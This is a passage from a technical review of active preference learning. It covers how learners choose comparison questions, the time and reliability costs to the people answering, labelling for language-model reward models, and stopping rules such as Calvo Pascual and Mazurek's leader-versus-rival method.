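In simulations of two tasks with one or two neglected features, the adjusted starting distribution improved the reward over ordinary active learning by 13.0% after five questions and 11.3% after ten. The largest improvement in any setting was 30.8%, after four questions.

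Explanations had mixed effects in simulation. When the person had neglected only one feature, results improved over the first few questions and then got worse. The answers showed how the person felt about that feature, but not how to balance it against the others. Adding explanations to ordinary active learning worsened the final result in all four settings. Merker and colleagues suggest widening the person's attention as the learner becomes more certain, but they haven't tested this.

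In a study where 12 people answered ten questions per task, the adjusted distribution and the explanations each improved the learned reward, and using both improved it by more than the sum of their separate effects. However, the learner received a correct list of neglected features, and the participants were told what to value. A wrong list would direct both the questions and the person's attention to the wrong features. Some participants also disliked focusing on a single feature, and one wasn't sure how much to prioritise it over the others.

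### From saved questions to saved hours

Asking fewer questions matters more when each one takes longer to answer. Comparing two short texts may take seconds, but someone comparing two settings of a wearable robot has to try both. Park and Collins (2026) assume two minutes per question in *Simultaneous Forward and Inverse Human-in-the-Loop Optimization*.

Park and Collins's learner must learn both what a setting does to the person's body and how much the person values the result. Ordinary information gain accounts for only the person's values. Park and Collins look one step ahead at both and choose the setting whose trial would most reduce uncertainty about a group of other settings that the person might or might not prefer to the current one.

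The table shows how many questions it took to predict 90% of new comparisons correctly, averaged over 30 simulated users with eight relevant outcomes.

| How the learner chooses questions | Questions | Time at two minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 958 | 31.9 hours |
| Information gain | 563 | 18.8 hours |
| Park and Collins's rule | 413 | 13.8 hours |

Park and Collins's rule saves 545 questions, or about 18 hours, compared with random choice. But the remaining 14 hours are far too long for most people. Much of that time goes into predicting close comparisons, where choosing the wrong setting would make little difference to the person. When Park and Collins left out the closest comparisons, their rule reached the same accuracy after about 50 questions, which would take less than two hours.

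All of these users were simulated. Real people might take longer, get tired or change their minds, so 18 hours is only an illustration of the possible saving.

Choosing comparisons by information gain did not always take fewer questions than choosing them at random, and with the largest number of outcomes tested it took more. Park and Collins suggest that it picks pairs for which the candidate reward models give different predictions only because there is little data near those pairs.

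### Batches, crowds and language models

Developers of language models usually send out many comparisons at once, so they can't choose each question based on the previous answer. If a learner took the 1,000 pairs with the highest information gain, many of them might provide nearly the same information.

Liu and colleagues describe a standard remedy from statistics, *optimal design*. With fixed features, the information in one comparison depends on the difference between the two texts' features and on the factor p(1 − p), where p is the probability that the person prefers the first text. This factor is 0.25 when the texts have equal scores, 0.10 when their scores differ by 2 points and 0.007 when they differ by 5. The most informative pairs therefore have very different features but similar scores.

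The learner scores a batch of comparisons by adding up their information in a matrix and taking its determinant, then looks for the batch with the highest score. A batch scores zero if it reveals nothing about some combination of features. For example, if there are two features, two questions about the first score zero, while one question about each scores above zero. Liu and colleagues caution that these methods often rely on a local approximation of the reward model, and that researchers have not fully studied how accurate this approximation is for deep networks.

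Labellers also differ in reliability. If the Bradley–Terry model has a separate scale for each person, the learner can choose whom to ask as well as which pair to show them. Someone may be reliable about medicine but not about poetry, so newer versions of the model let reliability vary with the topic.

Reliability doesn't capture differences in values, though. If half of the labellers like short answers and the other half like long ones, no single score can represent both groups. Developers have to decide whose preferences the model should represent before they can say which comparison is most informative.

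This problem may explain the most important negative result. Zhou and Biyik repeated their robot experiments with labels from a crowd of real people, and active choice did not beat random choice with any of the five methods. None of the methods predicted the people's answers well either. Zhou and Biyik think the labellers probably had different preferences from one another, which their models could not represent.

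Nadagouda and colleagues studied a setting closer to language models, using real preferences between summaries of Reddit posts from three people who had each compared between 837 and 1,874 pairs. A fixed language model converted each summary into features, and the learner estimated each person's favourite point. Their filtering method predicted preferences about as well as a search through all the available pairs, in much less time. More aggressive filtering made selection even faster, but the learner then needed somewhat more answers to reach the same accuracy.

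That result shows that a learner can choose comparisons between texts quickly. But neither it nor the robot experiments settle whether active choice beats random choice when developers train the whole reward model on answers from a crowd. Zhou and Biyik say it is unclear whether their method would work at that scale. Information gain also failed with many outcomes in Park and Collins's simulations, which is a reason for caution because language models have thousands of features.

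Developers can test whether actively choosing pairs helps on their own data by having people also label a random set of pairs, training one reward model on each set, and comparing the two models on further random pairs. The test pairs must be random because actively chosen pairs are unusually difficult or unusual in content, so accuracy on them is weak evidence of accuracy on ordinary text.

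## The burden on the person and when to stop asking

Thirty comparisons can take less than a minute or almost a quarter of an hour, depending on what the person has to compare. In *Exploring Perceived Vulnerability of Pedestrians* (2023), people took 1.4 seconds on average to judge each pair of pictured pedestrians. In *Integrating Response Time and Attention Duration in Bayesian Preference Learning* (2025), 30 students took 28.6 seconds on average to compare two mobile phone contracts on six criteria, such as the monthly fee and the amount of data.

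The number of questions is a poor measure of burden. *Asking More Informative Questions for Grounded Retrieval* (2023) treats the total load as depending on both the number of questions and the load of each one. Its method cut the number from 3.3 to 1.7 in an easy task by asking open questions such as "What is next to the knife?", but nobody measured whether those questions took more effort to answer.

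### Close comparisons are slow and unreliable

According to *Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference*, people take longest to choose between two options they value equally, and choose faster as their preference gets stronger. The pedestrian study shows a similar pattern, with people taking 0.47 seconds to choose between a woman with no wheelchair or cane and a woman in a wheelchair, and 2.83 seconds to choose between a man and a woman who both used canes.

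Close comparisons also produce less reliable answers. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 questions, with up to ten sessions over two weeks, and six pairs came up repeatedly. The 52 people analysed in the larger of two studies gave their own usual answer 99.0 to 99.6% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, but only 85.8 to 87.9% of the time on three controversial pairs.

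The complexity of a question doesn't explain this difference, because one of the easy pairs differed on five features, as did all three controversial ones. People's answers were less stable when the weights fitted to those answers gave the two patients similar scores. People also took longer when they departed from their usual answer, averaging 11.4 to 13.7 seconds rather than 9.1 to 10.0.

In the earlier simulations of mistaken answers, a confidence degree of α meant an error rate of (1 − α)/2. If we count every departure from a person's usual answer as an error, α should be at least 0.98 for the easy pairs and between 0.72 and 0.76 for the controversial ones. A single value for all answers would be wrong for one group or the other. These figures may be too optimistic, because this method doesn't count a mistake that someone makes every time.

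Learners that look for an even split can ask questions that are hard to answer. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot learning how fast to move, between 0 and 10 metres per second. To cut the range in half, it asks whether the person prefers 4.9 or 5.1, which few people could tell apart.

One popular rule, *volume removal*, even gives its highest possible score to a pair of identical options. It scores a question by how much of the probability over the weights an answer removes on average, before rescaling. With identical options, either answer halves the probability of every candidate set of weights, so half the probability counts as removed although the learner learns nothing. Information gain scores such a pair zero because it subtracts the uncertainty that comes from the person.

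Bıyık and colleagues compared the two rules with 15 people in two simulated tasks and 12 people using a real robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each rule in random order. In all three tasks, people rated the information-gain questions as easier. In the two simulated tasks, they also preferred the behaviour the robot learned from those questions.

Choosing questions by information gain avoids hard ones only if the response model predicts which ones are hard. *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL* (2022) reports that pairs chosen because several reward models disagreed about them often looked identical to people. Its remedy was to let people skip questions and to choose more of the pairs at random.

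### Letting people say that it is too close

*DAPPER* (2025) measured how often people can't choose. Five people watched 105 pairs of videos of a four-legged robot and picked the video in each pair whose height and tilt were closer to a reference video, or answered "Can't decide". They were undecided on about 60% of the most similar pairs and on none of the pairs that differed most. When they did choose, they were right more than 80% of the time, even on the most similar pairs. Forcing them to choose every time would probably have added many guesses.

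An undecided answer is also informative. Suppose someone says that ham and duck are too close to call, meaning their scores differ by at most half a point. Then 10w − 7 is between −0.5 and 0.5, so w is between 0.65 and 0.75. This range is much narrower than the one an answer of "ham" or "duck" would leave, and the person can lose at most half a point by taking either sandwich.

The learner has to model such answers properly. *A practical guide and software for analysing pairwise comparison experiments* (2017) simulated 10,000 experiments in which each "no preference" counted as half a vote for each option. The estimates looked more precise but had a larger error. Bıyık and colleagues instead extend the Bradley–Terry model with a smallest noticeable difference, δ. With δ = 1, the modelled person answers "About Equal" 46% of the time when the options have the same value and 4% of the time when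 they differ by 4 points. In their simulations, offering this answer consistently reduced the number of wrong choices. The learner can also estimate δ for each person, since some people call a tie more readily than others.

### Confidence, waiting and fatigue

Asking for a confidence degree requires the person to respond twice to every question. The time they take to answer could serve as a substitute, since it is "essentially free to collect" (*Preference Learning with Response Time*, 2025).

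*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) combined choices with response times in simulations based on three real datasets, and the learner needed less data than with choices alone. The times helped most on questions where the person had a strong preference. The choice is predictable on such questions and adds little, but a fast answer shows how strong the preference is. Response times could make these easy questions more useful and reduce the need for questions about closely matched options.

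However, a single response time is weak evidence. In the kidney study, the median was 8 seconds for unusual answers and 6 for usual ones, and many other things can delay someone by two seconds.

Waiting for the next question adds to the burden. The Bayesian method for Choquet integrals described earlier took 35 seconds per question, which would more than double the length of a session about phone contracts. A learner could avoid shorter waits by preparing the next question for both possible answers while the person is thinking. At 5 seconds per question, this would take 10 seconds, less than the median of around 20 seconds that people took to answer a question about phone contracts.

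Another option is to ask several questions at once. In *ProCompNav* (2026), 20 people answered three yes-or-no questions in a batch and three that were spread out. Fourteen preferred the batch and 12 were faster with it, but with so few people both results could be due to chance. In a batch, the learner can't adapt each question to the previous answer.

People often drop out of long sessions. Nearly half of those who started the heart-transplant survey quit, and only 29 of the 82 people in the larger kidney study gave all 600 answers. Neither study shows how much of this was due to fatigue. Most simulations in this field assume that people answer the fiftieth question as reliably as the first.

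### Ratings, rankings and larger sets

A score from 1 to 100 carries up to 6.6 bits of information, while a comparison carries at most one. But scores are slower to give and often less accurate. *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* (Shah, Parekh and colleagues, 2014) reports seven experiments with 100 crowd workers each. At least half of the tasks had correct answers, such as the areas of circles or the ages of people in photographs. Each worker either gave numbers or said which of two items had the larger number.

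According to the revised figures in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), comparing items took 27 to 56% less time than scoring them in all seven tasks and produced fewer errors in six. These times are for whole tasks, and each comparison covers two items while a score covers one. In the two tasks without correct answers, which most resemble preferences, "error" meant how often people disagreed with each other. It was 44% for comparisons and 42% for scores with advertising taglines, and 31% and 35% with search results. In these experiments, then, the main advantage of comparisons for matters of taste was speed.

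Checco and Demartini (2016), in *Pairwise, Magnitude, or Stars*, had 600 crowd workers judge ten paintings in three ways: with one to five stars, with any positive number, and by comparing all 45 pairs. The workers then saw the three rankings without labels and chose the one that best matched their taste. Leaving out ties, 243 chose the ranking from comparisons, 107 the one from stars and 98 the one from positive numbers. However, the comparisons took the longest overall, and their ranking used 45 answers instead of ten. Choosing a positive number took the most time per question.

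A ranking gives several comparisons in one question. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* (2018) timed crowd workers who ranked hotels described by four attributes. Ranking a list took about 5.33 seconds per hotel. Picking and ordering the best k of ten hotels took about 32.25 + 1.38k seconds. The table combines these times with the maximum information in each answer, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of possible answers.

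| Question | Seconds | Most information (bits) | Bits per 10 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank 2 hotels | 10.7 | 1.0 | 0.9 |
| Rank 4 hotels | 21.3 | 4.6 | 2.2 |
| Rank 10 hotels | 53.3 | 21.8 | 4.1 |
| Pick the best of 10 | 33.6 | 3.3 | 1.0 |
| Pick and order the best 4 of 10 | 37.8 | 12.3 | 3.3 |

The figures overstate the efficiency of long rankings because they are calculated as if every order were equally likely, whereas a preference model rules out most orders. Four sandwiches can be ordered in 24 ways, but only seven are possible under the weighted sum. If every w is equally likely, a full ranking gives 2.0 bits, not 4.6. At the speeds in the table, that is 0.93 bits per 10 seconds, almost the same as for one well-chosen comparison. Rankings have a clearer advantage when the learner has little information about how the alternatives are related or can't adapt its questions.

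People may prefer ranking items to comparing pairs, even if ranking takes more effort. In *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (2018), participants answered about 15 pairwise comparisons in one minute, or 8 to 10 questions that involved ranking or grouping jobs. Ranking was the most common favourite, although participants found it slightly more effort. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), ten experts compared whole groups of videos at once. Nine found this efficient, but it demanded more concentration than comparing pairs.

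A method that takes longer can still feel less demanding. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026), a study of assistive robots for people with paralysis, participants took about two minutes longer to describe their preferences in free speech or text than to fill in a questionnaire, but they rated the descriptions as less demanding, both mentally and physically. The study also included comparisons, but it used all 153 pairs of 18 robot settings, so it doesn't show how free text would compare with a short adaptive session of comparisons.

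### Four ways to decide when to stop

The learner can stop too early and recommend a poor alternative, or too late and waste the person's time. The main stopping rules differ in what they guarantee.

| Rule | The learner stops when | What the person gets | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret threshold | minimax regret is below a tolerance | a limit on the loss | the limit fails if an answer is wrong |
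| Fixed budget | it has asked a set number of questions | a session of known length | the accuracy is unknown |
| Error probability | the chance of a bad choice is below a limit | a stated risk | the risk depends on the assumed noise and prior |
| Cost and benefit | no question is worth what it costs | no question that costs more than it is expected to bring | someone has to put a price on effort |

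A learner can combine them, for instance by adding a budget to any of the other three so that the session always ends.

The cost-and-benefit rule uses the expected value of information (EVOI), the average improvement in the recommendation that an answer would bring. If c(Q) is the cost of question Q, the learner stops when

EVOI(Q) < c(Q) for every question Q.

Suppose every w is equally likely in the sandwich example, the person makes no mistakes, and each question annoys them as much as getting a sandwich that scores 0.05 points lower. Asking about cheese and duck is worth 0.89 points, so the learner asks.

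- If the person chooses cheese, the best second question is cheese or ham. It is worth 0.063 points, so the learner asks it, and the answer identifies the best sandwich.
- If the person chooses duck, the best second question is ham or duck. It is worth only 0.046 points, so the learner stops and recommends duck.

At a cost of 0.1 points per question, the learner would stop after the first answer in both cases.

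This rule looks only one question ahead, so it can stop too soon. Suppose flat A is worth 10 to the person. Flat B is worth 18 if they want both a garden and a quiet street, and 0 otherwise. The two wishes are independent, and each has a probability of one half. After a single "yes", flat B has an expected value of only 9, so no single question can change the recommendation, and each has an EVOI of zero. Asking both questions would raise the expected value of the recommended flat by 2.

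Bıyık and colleagues use information gain instead of EVOI and prove that stopping is then optimal exactly when every question's information gain is less than the effort of answering it. A series of questions can't provide more information than the sum of what each would provide if asked now, so if no single question is worth the effort, no series is either. However, the learner is then comparing effort with bits of information, and a bit may have no effect on the recommendation.

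Both versions need an estimate of the burden of each question. *A Cost-Effective Framework for Preference Elicitation and Aggregation* uses the crowd workers' hourly wage, which puts ranking two hotels at about one cent. At that price, a learner helping someone book a hotel should keep asking until another answer is worth no more than a cent on average, but most customers would leave long before then. A realistic estimate would have to include boredom and the risk that the person gives up, and it would rise during the session.

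The burden could also depend on the content of the question. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain* (2026), 1,200 people looked at pictures of everyday objects, closed them, and ranked the objects' visual features by how memorable and useful they were for identification. The learner uses these rankings to weigh information gain against mental effort and ease of response.

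### Testing the leader against its rivals

Calvo Pascual and Mazurek's method estimates a priority for each alternative from answers about how many times better one is than another. It has its own rules for choosing questions and for stopping.

1. Ask enough comparisons to link all the alternatives, directly or through others. With n alternatives, the simulations started with n comparisons.
2. Estimate all the priorities and rank the alternatives.
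3. Compare the leader with the highest-ranked rival that it has not yet met. If it has met them all, do the same for the alternative in second place, and so on.
4. Update the ranking after every answer, so that both the leader and the order of its rivals can change.
5. Stop when the risk of a costly mistake is low enough, or at a maximum number of questions.

An analogy with electrical circuits explains the reason for asking about the leader directly. If every answered comparison is a wire with a resistance of 1, the variance of the estimated relative priority of two alternatives is the *effective resistance* R between them times the variance of a single answer.

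Suppose water and milk are linked only through coffee, tea and beer. The chain has four comparisons, so R = 4, and the errors of all four add up. Asking about water and milk directly adds a wire of resistance 1 alongside the chain, which changes R to

R/(1 + R) = 4/5 = 0.8.

One question thus removes 80% of the variance, and Calvo Pascual and Mazurek prove that no other single question would remove as much. The proof doesn't show which pair the learner should focus on, so concentrating on the leader is still a rule of thumb.

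To decide when to stop, the learner calculates an upper limit on the probability that the leader isn't the best:

limit = sum over rivals of F(−lead / (s × √R)).

"Lead" is the estimated difference between the logarithms of the two priorities, and s is the estimated size of a typical error. F is the cumulative probability of Student's t distribution, a bell curve with thick tails that allow for uncertainty about s. A rival contributes less to the limit if the leader is further ahead of it or if the learner has compared the two more directly.

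The paper illustrates this with published judgements about the consumption of seven drinks. After six comparisons, water leads. With an assumed error size of 0.3, the formula gives the following contributions:

| Rival | Water's estimated lead | R | Contribution to the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 2 times | 1 | 0.074 |
| Soda | 2 times | 1 | 0.074 |
| Tea | 4 times | 2 | 0.041 |
| Beer | 4 times | 3 | 0.058 |
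| Milk | 4 times | 4 | 0.074 |
| Wine | 12 times | 5 | 0.033 |
| Total | | | 0.353 |

Milk seems to be much further behind than coffee, but it contributes as much because its estimate depends on a long chain. The limit falls to 0.143 after the person compares water with tea, and to 0.049 after they compare water with beer. If the acceptable risk is 10%, the learner stops after 8 of the 21 possible comparisons.

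Milk contributes more to the limit than tea does, so asking about milk first might be better. A variant of the method chooses the question that should reduce the limit most. With 15 alternatives and 30 comparisons, it found the best alternative 1.0 to 1.5 percentage points more often than the simpler rule, a difference that could be due to chance.

### What the stopping rule saved

When two alternatives are almost equally good, proving which is better can take many questions and bring almost no benefit. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek therefore recommend a tolerance of 5%. The learner adds 0.051 (−ln 0.95) to each lead in the formula, which then gives an upper bound on the probability that the best alternative's priority exceeds the leader's by more than 5%. The learner stops when this bound is at most 10%, or after 2n questions beyond the first n.

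The rule was tested on 1,000 simulated people in each of six settings. An error factor of 1.35 means a typical answer is too high or too low by that factor.

| Alternatives | Typical error factor | Average additional questions | Saved, compared with 2n | Runs stopped by the limit | Of these, loss above 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 1.16 | 14.0 | 36% | 68% | 0.4% |
| 11 | 1.35 | 16.4 | 25% | 51% | 1.8% |
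| 11 | 1.65 | 18.2 | 17% | 36% | 7.6% |
| 15 | 1.16 | 20.2 | 33% | 70% | 0.1% |
| 15 | 1.35 | 23.7 | 21% | 49% | 3.5% |
| 15 | 1.65 | 26.6 | 11% | 28% | 9.5% |

The rule saved 11 to 36% of the additional questions, or 8 to 24% of all questions, including the first n. Among the runs that it stopped, at most 9.5% exceeded the tolerance. This is just within the guaranteed 10%, although the confidence interval for that figure reaches 13.5%. The guarantee doesn't cover runs that reached the maximum number of questions, which were the majority in the noisiest settings. The learner should therefore show the person why it stopped.

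The results depend on how much noise the learner assumes at the start. The table uses a cautious error size of 0.6. With 0.3, as in the drinks example, the learner stopped earlier, but in the noisiest settings, 17.1 to 17.7% of the runs that it stopped exceeded the tolerance.

The saving is also smaller than it looks. In five of the six settings, a learner that asked a fixed number of questions, at least equal to the rule's average, found the best alternative about as often as the rule did. The rule did better in the sixth, which was one of the settings with the smallest errors. Its main benefit may be that it finds a suitable number of questions without anyone choosing one in advance, and shows how much risk remains.

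Calvo Pascual and Mazurek also derived a guarantee that needs no probabilities. A leader that has beaten every rival by a large enough margin would still win if the person answered all the remaining comparisons, provided the answers are consistent enough. With 11 or more alternatives, this guarantee covered at most 0.2% of the leaders that had won all their comparisons, although most of these leaders would have stayed ahead.

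All these people were simulated. They never got tired, and their errors had the same typical size on every pair, whereas the reliability of the people in the kidney study depended on how close the comparison was. Calvo Pascual and Mazurek say the main next step is a test with real users that measures time, accuracy and perceived effort.
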